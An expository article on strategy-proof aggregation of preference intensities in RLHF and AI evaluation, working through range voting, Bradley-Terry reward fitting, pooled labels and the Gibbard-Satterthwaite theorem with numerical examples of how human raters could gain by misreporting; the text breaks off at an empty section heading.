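# Strategy-proof aggregation of preference intensities in AI training and evaluation

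## Preference intensities, group utility and strategic reports

Developers of AI models often ask many people to judge the same outputs, then combine the judgments into one number that they use to train the model or rank it against others. Researchers who study strategy-proof aggregation look for ways to combine judgments so that no participant gains by misreporting their preferences. This is harder when the rule counts how strongly people prefer an output as well as which output they prefer, because anyone who knows the rule may then have a reason to exaggerate.

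Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each score three draft answers to a customer's question from 0 to 10, and the developer trains a model towards the answer with the highest total. In the last column of the table, only Ben's score for the balanced answer changes.

| Answer | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total | Total if Ben scores "balanced" 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Balanced | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 14 |
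| Detailed | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

With honest scores, the balanced answer wins by 21 to 20. Ben rates it 7, but he rates his favourite, the detailed answer, 10. He falsely scores the balanced answer 0, which makes the detailed answer win, as any score below 6 would have done. Ann then gets an answer she rates 0 instead of one she rates 6.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the same temptation where the outcome is an overall rating. A user reports 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale to pull the overall rating towards their true score. They say that current practice largely ignores this and averages the reported ratings. Scores of this kind are used in real training. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for training reward models (models that learn from human judgments to assign each output a number), about 1,000 annotators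 scored pairs of answers on five-point scales.

### Ordinal and cardinal preferences

Ben's ranking (detailed, balanced, terse) is an ordinal preference. A cardinal preference also includes how far apart the options are. The economist John Harsanyi calls a person's utility function ordinal if only its levels are comparable, and cardinal if the differences between levels are comparable too (Harsanyi, 2008, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*).

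The usual way to give meaning to differences in utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who measured preferences through gambles. Suppose Ben likes the detailed answer most and the terse one least, and we assign them utilities 1 and 0. The balanced answer has utility 0.7 if he is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that yields the detailed answer with probability 0.7 and the terse one otherwise. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds the whole scale this way from four axioms: the person can compare any two gambles, the comparisons are transitive, mixing the same third gamble into both sides never reverses a preference, and no option is so good or bad that small probabilities of it cannot be traded off. The utility of any gamble is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

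The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. If we multiply Ben's 0, 0.7 and 1 by 20 and add 5, the new numbers 5, 19 and 25 describe the same choices among gambles. An older complaint, which Harsanyi attributes to Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, is that these utilities only measure attitudes to gambling and have no place in ethics. A rater who gives a 7 out of 10 wasn't even asked about gambles, so the rating is a cardinal utility only if the rater happens to use the scale as one.

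The unit for one person's scores can be chosen freely when they are considered alone, but the choice can change the result when scores are summed across people. Adding 5 to each of Ben's honest scores in the table raises every total by 5, so the balanced answer still wins. Doubling his scores instead changes the totals to 10, 28 and 30, so the detailed answer wins, although the doubled scores describe Ben's preferences equally well. Harsanyi noted that adding utilities requires everyone's to be in the same units but does not require comparable zero points. A shared 0–10 form imposes a common unit. If all raters use the full range, it treats the distance between each rater's worst and best answer as equal, even for a rater who hardly cares.

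### Group utility as a weighted sum

The standard formula for combining cardinal utilities is

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ the weight on it. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gave the best-known argument for it. In the statement by Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the individuals and a planner who judges on their behalf all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. Stronger versions of the unanimity condition, which economists call Pareto conditions, make the weights non-negative or strictly positive.

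The proof relies on a coin toss, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate with two people. Each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, and the planner's runs from 0 (both get their worst) to 1 (both get their best). An outcome that gives the first person utility a and the second person utility b has value x to the planner.

- Gamble L yields that outcome on heads, and on tails both people get 0.
- Gamble M yields a for the first person and 0 for the second on heads, and 0 for the first and b for the second on tails.

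Each person has the same expected utility under L and M (a/2 for the first person and b/2 for the second), so the planner must be indifferent between the two lotteries. When only one person's utility varies, the planner's valuation must follow that person's, so the two outcomes in M are worth w₁a and w₂b to the planner. Equating the planner's expected values for L and M gives x/2 = (w₁a + w₂b)/2, so x = w₁a + w₂b.

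Someone who rejects the theorem can reject this step. The two people win or lose together under L, whereas one of them always gets nothing under M. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, points out that a group might prefer L because it is fairer, a preference the weighted sum cannot represent.

Harsanyi's theorem holds, although *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports a mistake in his original argument and cites later proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) adds that small violations of the Pareto condition still leave a rule close to a weighted sum. The theorem fixes the form of the rule but not how much each person's preferences count. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights depend on the particular utilities chosen for aggregation. Mongin answers with a version in which one set of weights serves for all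 possible utilities, but equal weights still need a further symmetry requirement.

The engineer Ralph Keeney came to the same formula from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. He proved that no such rule can do all of the following:

- produce a group ranking for every possible set of individual rankings;
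- never demote an option because someone has moved it up;
- keep the order of the remaining options when one drops out;
- allow either option of any pair to come out ahead for some set of rankings;
- avoid a dictator, a person whose preference between two options always becomes the group's.

Keeney's 1974 working paper, an earlier version under the same title, replaces the rankings in these conditions with cardinal utilities, which removes the impossibility. Any group utility that rises when any individual's utility rises then meets the conditions, and the simplest example is a sum with positive weights. Dropping an option does not change the utilities of the others, provided nobody rescales them, so the condition about dropped options can be met. With rankings alone, people are tempted to infer strength of preference from the distance between two positions, which changes when an option between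 them is dropped. In the 1975 version, Keeney shows that when options can be uncertain and the rule uses expected utilities, only the weighted sum meets the conditions.

Keeney's approach requires comparisons between people, which Arrow's framework excludes. Somebody must judge whether moving Ann from her worst outcome to her best matters more than doing the same for Ben, and Keeney assigns this task either to an outside planner or to the group itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. Harsanyi replied that they are often mistaken but not meaningless.

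### A consistent rule can still reward a false report

A rule can meet Keeney's conditions and still reward people like Ben for misstating their utilities, because Keeney takes each person's stated utilities as given. His conditions govern how the group's number responds to those inputs, and the sum in the opening table meets them in both columns of totals, including the one with Ben's false 0. The total for an answer rises and falls with each person's score for it. This property makes the rule acceptable to Keeney, but it also means that Ben can always push a rival answer down by giving it a lower score.

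Ruling that out takes a separate condition. Write uᵢ for the true utility of participant i, r₋ᵢ for whatever the others report, and f for the rule that turns reports into an outcome. The rule is strategy-proof, or truthful, if

uᵢ(f(uᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ))

for every participant, every true utility, every false report rᵢ and every set of reports by the others. If the rule uses chance, both sides are expected utilities. The demand is severe: one situation in which one person gains is enough to break it, and the opening table is such a situation. It does not matter that Ben might not know the other scores, or that against different raters the same lie could have let the terse answer win.

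A weaker standard, approximate strategy-proofness, subtracts a number ε from the right-hand side, so that a false report can benefit the person who makes it by at most ε. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes systems that learn a rule from data and penalise regret, the largest possible gain from a false report. An and Du warn that training can underestimate regret, because the search for the most beneficial false report can miss it. A small measured regret is therefore weaker evidence than a proved bound.

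Even a bad rule can be strategy-proof. A rule that always selects the terse answer is strategy-proof because reports have no effect. Unanimity excludes this rule by requiring that an option be selected with certainty if it is every participant's favourite. A dictatorship, which always selects the favourite of one fixed participant, is both strategy-proof and unanimous. The dictator gets the best outcome by telling the truth, and nobody else's report has any effect. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that dictatorships are the only rules without chance that meet both conditions when there are three or more options and participants may rank them in any order.

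### How choices become intensities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators typically see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, without giving either a numerical score (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). Developers fit a reward model to these choices. They then train the language model towards answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. If the penalty is light, even a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability from one answer to another.

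The link between choices and rewards is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance that a rater chooses A over B. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Fitting uses the formula in reverse to turn choice frequencies into intensities. If raters choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is about 1, and if they choose A in 99 of 100, it is about 4.6. Adding a constant to every reward changes no probability, so the zero is again arbitrary, while the unit comes from the assumed amount of noise in people's choices.

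That assumption matters a great deal, because a rater with a mild but perfectly steady preference looks the same as a rater with an enormous one. Likewise, 73% may mean that every rater wavers, or that 73% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth, and that where people really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences.

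A rater can exploit this without stating any number, by choosing as if the gap were 4.6 when it is 1. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define misreporting this way, as answering according to a false reward function. A rule is strategy-proof if no false function gives the labeler a higher expected return from the final trained model than the true one. They exclude labelers who flip individual answers after forming them, because that would mix manipulation with the correction of noise.

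### Participants, errors and sabotage

Raters can falsify a score, the winner of a comparison or, if they are asked for it, the strength of a preference. Principals, the people or organisations whose objectives a shared model should serve, submit more information, such as a reward function over all outputs. They can inflate the numbers in it or misstate the objective altogether. Developers whose models compete on a leaderboard care about their rank and can distort the votes or test scores behind it.

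Papers on raters differ in what they assume raters want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers care about the final model's behaviour, while Hao and Duan assume that raters want the largest possible weight in future rounds of averaging. A rule that is truthful under one motive may not be truthful under the other, so a theorem that a rule is truthful means little unless the assumed motive is known. Neither assumption is based on observations of raters at work, and Hao and Duan generated their raters' preferences at random for their simulation.

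Honest raters also disagree a great deal, so an unusual score is poor evidence of a lie. *Poolwise* (2026) compares single HelpSteer2 annotators with the others who scored the same answers and finds a reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness and only 0.26 for coherence. Independent careless errors tend to cancel out as raters are added, whereas a strategic report is skewed in the direction the rater wants.

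Dataset builders mostly filter out disagreement, whatever its cause. *HelpSteer2* dropped answers whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most in preference strength. Such filters remove accidental errors and lone exaggerations, but they also remove sincere minority views. They don't catch a strategic rater who stays just within the tolerance.

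Sabotage needs yet another set of defences. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their problem from research on adversarial corruption, in which an attacker alters some fraction of the data and the aim is to limit the damage. A strategic rater stops lying once lying brings no benefit, but a saboteur who wants the model to fail may have no reason to stop. If the rule is strategy-proof for that preference too, the saboteur will report it honestly and the rule will count it like any other.

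## How overstated intensities change a score or a reward model

### Averages

If a developer averages scores on a scale without ends, one rater who knows the other scores can make the average come out at any number she likes. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, prove this by writing down the score she needs. Suppose n raters have equal weight and the other n − 1 scores add up to S. If she reports r, the average is (S + r)/n. To bring it to a target x, she reports

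r = nx − S

If nine raters each give an answer 5 and a tenth rater wants the average to be 7, she reports 10 × 7 − 45 = 25. The proof also covers unequal weights, so she can do this even with a small weight. If she has one-tenth the weight of each other rater, she reports 187.

A scale from 0 to 10 rules out both reports. She can then move the average by at most 10/n points, where n is the number of people who score that answer. If ten people score it, the limit is one point. Allouah and colleagues point out that when there are many items, most of them get scores from only a small fraction of voters. A project with a thousand raters may still have only three scores per answer, so one rater can move an answer's average by up to 3.3 points.

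A scale from 0 to 10 limits how far a rater can move the average, but it doesn't make honesty her best choice. Say she thinks the answer deserves a 7 and wants the average as close to 7 as possible, while the other nine scores average m. Her best report is 7 + 9(7 − m), or the nearer end of the scale if that is off the scale. This equals her honest score only if m is 7. Once m is more than a third of a point below 7, her best report is 10. With a hundred raters, a difference of just over 0.03 is enough. In a large group, then, nearly everyone who disagrees with the average does best by reporting 0 or 10, the extreme scores that Hao and Duan describe.

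The average changes meaning if all raters reason this way. Suppose eight raters think an answer deserves 7 and two think it deserves 2. The average of their honest scores is 6. The two report 0 to pull the average down, and the eight each report 8.75 to bring it to exactly 7. No rater can then move the average closer to the score they think the answer deserves by changing their own report. The average would also be 7 if the two dissenters thought the answer deserved 1 or 5.

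### Range voting

Range voting selects the option with the highest total score. The developer in the opening example used it, and only Ben lied. But once one rater lies, the others may have a reason to respond. The first three rows of this table give three raters' true scores.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Honest totals | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1 |
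| Rater 2 lowers A to 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Rater 1 then lowers B to 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |

With honest scores, A wins. Rater 2 prefers B and lowers his score for A to 0, which makes B win and raises his utility from 0.6 to 1. Rater 1's utility falls from 1 to 0.7, so she lowers her score for B to 0, and A wins again.

Rater 3 may then change her scores, since she likes C best and gets only 0.5 from A. If she lowers both A and B to 0, all three options tie at 1. If the developer breaks ties by a fair draw, her expected utility is (0.5 + 0.2 + 1)/3, or about 0.57. Rater 2 expects about 0.53 from the draw but would get 0.6 from A, so he raises A back to his honest score of 0.6. The totals are then 1.6, 1 and 1, and no rater can gain by changing a score.

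A wins in the end, as it would have with honest scores, but the totals are badly wrong. B ends up level with C instead of just behind A. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a winner, but a reward model trained on these totals would learn that B is as poor an answer as C.

An obvious but partial fix is to rescale each ballot so that the rater's lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This cancels the effect of doubling every score on a ballot, but a rater can still lie about the option in the middle, because rescaling fixes only the top and bottom scores. In the example, rescaling changes only rater 3's honest ballot, which becomes 0.375, 0 and 1. The honest totals are now 1.975, 1.7 and 1, so A wins. If rater 2 lowers A, their middle option, to 0, B wins by 1.7 to 1.375. If rater 1 then lowers B, their middle option, to 0, B's total falls to 1 and A wins again.

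When there are many voters, a ballot matters only if two options are almost level, and its chance of tipping the balance grows with the gap between the scores it gives them. A strategic voter therefore makes that gap as wide as the scale allows. In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier (2014) study rules that add up the points on ballots. They call a ballot extremal if it does not amount to an abstention and is not a mixture of other available ballots. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections.

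On a form that runs from 0 to 10, a 6 is a mixture of 0 and 10, so the extremal ballots contain only 0s and 10s. These are also the ballots of approval voting, in which voters say yes or no to each option. By this criterion, strategic voters in a large election use a score ballot as if it were an approval ballot. The equivalence does not hold for small electorates, and the earlier working paper *Overstating* (2010) adds that voters in them no longer need to overstate. Ben, for example, would have done just as well by giving the balanced answer a 5 instead of a 0. If only three raters score each answer, each answer has a small electorate, even if the project employs many people.

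### One reward function for each rater

RLHF raters who only choose between answers can also mislead the developer by labelling according to a false reward function. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Their small example has two raters and two features, which we can call warmth and sourcing. Rater 1 cares only about warmth, so her weights are (1, 0), and Rater 2 cares only about sourcing, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has a value of ½ on each feature, while answer b has ¾ on warmth and 0 on sourcing.

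| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true reward | ½ | ¾ |
| Rater 2, true reward | ½ | 0 |
| True total | 1 | ¾ |
| Rater 1, reward under false weights (1, −1) | 0 | ¾ |
| Total with rater 1's false weights | ½ | ¾ |

The training method in the example, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates a reward function for each rater and chooses the policy with the highest total reward. It uses cautious estimates where data are scarce, but here there are enough data for exact estimates. With honest labels, the method selects a. If rater 1 labels as though she disliked sourcing, the method selects b, which raises her utility from ½ to ¾ and lowers the true total from 1 to ¾.

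Rater 1's false labels would be hard to spot. When two answers differ only by one unit of sourcing, she has no preference, so if she were honest she would pick each one half the time. To imitate the weights (1, −1), she picks the one with less sourcing 73% of the time.

She could also make b win without inventing a dislike, by labelling as if she cared about warmth three times as much as she does. With the weights (3, 0), a totals 2 and b totals 2¼. A developer can block that by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but the invented dislike still works. Her weights (1, −1) become about (0.71, −0.71), and b wins by 0.53 to 0.5. As in range voting, a common scale stops a rater from inflating everything at once but still lets her misstate how the parts compare.

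Changing the objective does not help either. MaxMin-RLHF, another method that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine, looks for the policy that is best for the worst-off rater. They keep the same two answers and rater 1's true weights, and give rater 2 the weights (½, ½). Answer a gives both raters ½, and answer b gives rater 2 only ⅜, so the method selects a. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to give her nothing. A method that must pick a single answer then picks b, which raises rater 1's true score from ½ to ¾ and lowers rater 2's from ½ to ⅜.

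The loss can be much larger than a quarter of the total. In a second construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, one rater uses a feature that nobody cares about. There are eleven raters, and each rater's weight vector can have a length of at most 10. Rater 1 cares only about humour and the other ten care only about accuracy, each with weight 1. Answer a has 0.99 of accuracy. Answer b has 0.1 of humour and 0.995 of the feature nobody cares about, say bullet points.

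With honest reports, answer a has a total of 9.9 and answer b has 0.1. Rater 1 then falsely reports a weight of 10 on bullet points and 0 on everything else. This raises b's reported total to 9.95, just enough to beat a. Rater 1 gains 0.1 and the other ten lose everything, so the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1. Giving b even less humour can bring the remaining share of the original true total arbitrarily close to zero. The proof sums the raters' utilities, while the paper defines welfare as their average, but this share is the same either way.

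This is a worst case, and it depends on an imbalance between the raters. Rater 1 may claim a weight of 10, while the ten people who want accuracy have a weight of only 1 each. If the developer rescaled all weights to length 10, answer a would total 99 and the lie would fail. Rater 1 also has to know which feature the others ignore and roughly how much they care about accuracy.

### Pooled labels

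Standard RLHF does not fit a reward function for each person. Developers pool the labels, usually without tracking who gave them, and fit one reward model to the lot. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out what the pooled model does for each rater. For a query with two possible answers, let α be the difference between the answers' features, μ the share of labels for the first answer and p the fitted probability of choosing it. When the fit is as good as it can be, the average of

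(μ − p)α

over all queries is zero. If the raters' utilities are weighted sums of the same features, the average of pα determines how well the model serves each of them. Replacing p with μ leaves that average unchanged, and so leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged. The model is therefore worth exactly as much to each rater as a procedure that draws one rater at random for every query and copies that person's label.

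This identity requires three conditions besides linear utilities. The queries in training must follow the same distribution as those in use. The developer must not add a penalty on large weights, because the penalty would shift the result. The model must answer with the fitted probabilities, so an answer with a 60% chance in the reward model appears 60% of the time.

Under these conditions, a rater always gains by reporting a scaled-up version of her true preferences, provided she supplies the same share of the labels on every query. Suppose she is one of ten equally active raters and prefers A to B by a gap of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her honest labels favour A about 73% of the time.

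| Gap she reports | Share of her labels for A | Change in the model's chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 73.1% | none |
| 2 | 88.1% | +1.5 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | +2.6 points |
| Always picks A | 100% | +2.7 points |

She exaggerates by giving labels that are more one-sided than her real preference would produce. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that there is no best report, because any finite gap leaves some labels for B and a larger gap removes a few more. The last row lies just outside the set of reports they consider, and a rater reaches it by picking A every time.

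Her potential gain is her share of the labels times the gap g times the chance that she would have picked the answer she likes less if she had labeled honestly. This gain is largest when g is about 1.3. If g is much smaller, she hardly cares about the result, and if it is much larger, she would nearly always have picked A anyway.

Whether any of this is lying is debatable. A developer who asks for the better answer presumably wants a rater who prefers A to pick A every time, but under the theory she is truthful only if she sometimes picks B, at the rate set by the formula. A careful rater who follows the instructions and a strategic rater who exaggerates may therefore give the same labels. Calling the labels strategic makes sense only if the rater would otherwise have picked B some of the time, for instance because her judgment varies from day to day.

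When every rater always picks the answer they prefer, they can't exaggerate any further. The model's chance of giving answer A then equals the share of raters who prefer A, and a rater can change their labels only by voting for the answer they like less. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategy-proof in this limit, where it amounts to a separate vote on each query. They also show that honest labels bring the model close to this limit if every rater has a clear preference on every query. The guarantee weakens if any rater is nearly indifferent on even one query.

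When raters always choose the option they prefer, their labels contain no information about intensity. Suppose six raters prefer A by a gap of 0.1 and four prefer B by a gap of 5. The six would gain 0.6 in total from A, and the four would gain 20 from B. If all ten waver as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the six pick A in 52.5% of their labels and the four in fewer than 1%, so the model gives A about 32% of the time. If they all label deterministically, it gives A 60% of the time, because the labels no longer reflect how weak the six raters' preference is. Even honest wavering conveys only part of the intensity, because a gap of 5 already puts over 99% of labels on one side, and a gap of 50 produces almost the same labels.

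### Training a policy on the reward model

In RLHF the language model does not simply answer with the fitted probabilities, because developers train it towards high reward. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the best policy under a penalty of strength β for moving away from it gives A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g/β))

where g is the fitted reward gap between A and B. At β = 1 this equals the fitted probability, and the scaling result applies as it stands. With a lighter penalty the policy still moves towards A whenever the share of labels for A rises, so for a single pair of answers a rater still gains by exaggerating, but the size of the gain depends much more on the other raters. Suppose she raises the pooled share of labels for A from 50% to 52%. At β = 0.1, the policy's chance of A jumps from 50% to 69%. If the share was already 70%, the policy gives A more than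 99.9% of the time and her exaggeration has almost no effect.

With three or more answers, the Borda count from voting theory becomes relevant. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) with showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences this way, and that this can give annotators a reason to misreport. An and Du add that RLHF uses the Borda count implicitly even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

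This follows from the condition for the best fit. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often and each answer has its own reward, an answer's fitted chances of winning, summed over its opponents, must match its observed wins. An answer with a higher reward has a better fitted chance against any opponent, so ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by wins. When raters label deterministically, counting wins is a Borda count. If some pairs come up more often than others, the order can change.

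A policy trained hard on such a reward model gives the answer with the most wins. A rater who scales up their preferences can then end up with a worse answer. Suppose rater 1 values A at 5.1, B at 5 and C at 0. Rater 2 always ranks C first, B second and A last. Rater 3 never picks A and chooses C over B 60% of the time. In the table, each rater contributes one label per pair on average.

| Wins | A | B | C |
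|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 labels honestly | 1.52 | 3.87 | 3.61 |
| Rater 1 multiplies her preferences by 20 | 1.88 | 3.52 | 3.60 |

Her honest labels make B win, which is worth 5 to her, while her exaggerated labels make C win, which is worth nothing to her. She only slightly prefers A to B and strongly dislikes C. Exaggerating her preference for A takes wins away from B, the only answer that could beat C. The result that scaling up always helps therefore does not carry over to a fully optimised policy.

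Other lies can benefit the rater even when all labels are deterministic. Suppose two raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. Honest labels give A eight pairwise wins and B seven. If the third rater instead labels as if his ranking were B, C, D, A, then A drops to six wins and B, his favorite, comes first with seven. Some pairs get unanimous labels, which would push the fitted rewards to infinity, but a small penalty on large rewards keeps them finite without changing their order. Deterministic labelling removes the incentive to lie when the model answers each query in proportion to the votes, but not when a policy learns to give the single answer with the highest reward.

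### Evidence about real raters

All the raters so far are hypothetical people who know the rule, can guess what the others will report, and care about the result. Núñez and Laslier's theory also concerns what strategic voters would do. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real choices, including those of 2,387 people who compared language model answers, but they assume the choices are sincere and use them to estimate preferences. Neither they nor Kleine Buening and colleagues document a rater on a commercial RLHF project who exaggerated to influence a model.

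People work hard to manipulate online systems. Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years, troll farms, and users of services such as Airbnb and Uber who try to damage other people's reputations or inflate their own. Most of this differs from a real rater overstating a real preference, since fake accounts add participants. Paid raters may also have less at stake, particularly if they never use the model they help to train.

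Extreme scores alone would not show how common exaggeration is, because a rater who gives many 0s and 10s may do so out of habit. Allouah and colleagues describe similar habits among reviewers of scientific papers, where junior reviewers may stick to "weak accept" and "weak reject" while others often use the strongest verdicts. A better test would have the same people score the same answers twice, once knowing that their scores will shape the model and once knowing that they won't.

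## What the manipulability theorems say when reports carry intensities

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Range voting and pooled labels both reward some false reports, so a developer might look for a better formula. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that the search has little hope once three or more options can win. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement. If a rule selects a single option from ranked ballots without using chance, at least one of the following holds:

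- some participant can gain from a false ranking in some situation;
- one participant is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win;
- no more than two options can ever win.

The theorem assumes that participants may rank the options in any order. If the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those nearer their own ideal, some rules based on the median are truthful. With only two options, majority voting is truthful, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option. The rule must also break ties without using chance. The result is the same whether or not ballots let participants rank two options as equal.

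A proof for two raters, Ann and Ben, shows where the third option matters. It assumes that the rule is truthful and unanimous and that neither rater is ever indifferent. Ben's menu is the set of options he can bring about by varying his report while Ann's stays fixed. A truthful rule must give Ben his favourite option on the menu, because otherwise he would submit the report that selects it. Ann's favourite is always on the menu, because if Ben also puts it first, a unanimous rule must choose it.

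1. *Ben's menu depends only on Ann's favourite.* Suppose two of Ann's possible reports both put A first, but B is on Ben's menu only after one of them. If Ben likes B best and A second, he gets B after that report and A after the other. Ann would then always submit the report that leads to A.
2. *The menu contains either Ann's favourite alone or every option.* Suppose Ann likes A best and the menu contains B but not C. It stays the same if she ranks C second. Let Ben rank C first and B second, so that he gets B. Ann prefers C to B and can get it by putting C first, since both raters then put it first.
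3. *The menu is of the same type for every favourite of Ann's.* Suppose it contains A alone when she puts A first, but every option when she puts B first. Let her true ranking be B, A, C, and let Ben like C best. If she is honest, C wins. If she puts A first, she gets A, which she prefers.

Either Ben's menu always contains only Ann's favourite, which makes her the dictator, or it always contains every option, which makes him the dictator. The last two steps of the proof require at least three options. With only A and B, the developer can select A whenever at least one rater prefers it, a rule that gives neither rater a reason to lie and has no dictator.

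The proof assumed unanimity, but any truthful rule that doesn't use chance already satisfies it for every option that can win. If some set of reports makes A win, and we change those reports one at a time so that each puts A first, A must keep winning. Otherwise, a participant who now likes A best could make A win by going back to their old report.

### Why scores do not help

This proof does not require the ballots to be rankings. Under any truthful rule without chance, the other participants' reports determine a menu of options, and a participant gets their favourite from that menu, whether they like it slightly or vastly more than the next option. Two score sheets that put the options in the same order must therefore lead to the same result. The developer could replace every score sheet with a ranking without changing the result, so the theorem for rankings applies. Filos-Ratsikas and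 Miltersen (2018) also point out in a footnote to *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that the theorem does not depend on ordinal ballots.

In the opening example, no answer is more than 4 points ahead of another on Ann's and Cara's scores, so Ben can make any of the three win. With all three on his menu, a truthful rule would have to select the detailed answer whenever he likes it best, whether he scores the balanced answer 1 or 9. Lying helps him because range voting doesn't do this.

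Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers any form of ballot, including those where no particular vote counts as honest. The test is whether each participant has a vote that is best for them whatever the others do. Approval voting fails this test. Suppose you prefer A to B and B to C, there is one other voter, and ties go to the option that comes last in the alphabet. If the other voter approves A and B, your best vote is to approve only A, because approving B too would create a tie that B wins. If the other voter approves B and C, your best vote is to approve both A and B, because approving only A would create a three-way tie that C wins.

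Intensities can affect a truthful rule only if the menu contains choices that depend on them. Lotteries create such choices. If Ben can have either the balanced answer for certain or a coin toss between the detailed and terse answers, his choice depends on whether he values the balanced answer more than the average of the other two. Payments also create such choices, because he can pay more for an answer he wants more, though a theorem by Roberts limits what payments can achieve. Deciding several issues at once has the same effect if he can give up influence on one query to gain influence on another.

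### Rules that use chance

A randomized rule uses the reports to assign each option a probability. This suits language models, since a model that samples its answers already assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each query. Gibbard studied such rules for ranked ballots without ties. He defined a rule as strategy-proof only if honesty is optimal for each participant, whatever utilities lie behind their true ranking.

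He proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral rules, which use only one participant's ballot, and duple rules, which let only two fixed options win. To run a mixture, the organiser draws one component rule at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it.

Random dictatorship, the simplest mixture of unilateral rules, draws a participant at random and selects their favourite option. A mixture of duple rules could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. A false ranking affects that vote only if it reverses the two options drawn, and then it can only change the winner to the option the participant likes less. Tossing a coin to decide between these two procedures is also strategy-proof.

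In his proof, Gibbard considers a rater who swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot. Suppose that swapping her second and third choices raised the chance of her first choice. If her first choice is worth far more to her than anything else, she would gain by misreporting her order. If the swap lowered that chance, a rater who truly held the swapped order would gain by reporting the original one. So under a truthful rule, a swap only moves probability between the two swapped options, and never away from the one that moves up. Gibbard splits the amount that moves into a part that depends only on her own ballot, which gives the unilateral rules, and a part that depends on how all participants order those two options, which gives the duple rules.

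Gibbard thinks these mixtures are grossly defective ways of making a community's decisions. Salvador Barberà was more hopeful. In Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's summary, he considered the class rich and thought it included many reasonable rules. But if there are at least three options and the rule must never select one when everyone prefers another, only random dictatorships remain. The duple rules are excluded because everyone may prefer a third option to the two that a duple rule chooses between.

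A random dictatorship can still give everyone a worse lottery than they could have had. Suppose Ann and Ben each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. Choosing the dictator with a fair coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, although both would prefer the compromise for certain. Gibbard shows that only a plain dictatorship is strategy-proof and always avoids this inefficiency.

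Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a more extreme case in which a thousand voters each have a different favourite and all rank the same other option second. Random dictatorship never selects that option.

Gibbard's theorem does not fully extend to ballots with ties. In a serial dictatorship, a second participant chooses among the dictator's tied favorites. This rule is truthful, but it is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. When nobody reports a tie, every truthful rule still behaves like such a mixture.

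### Hylland's theorem

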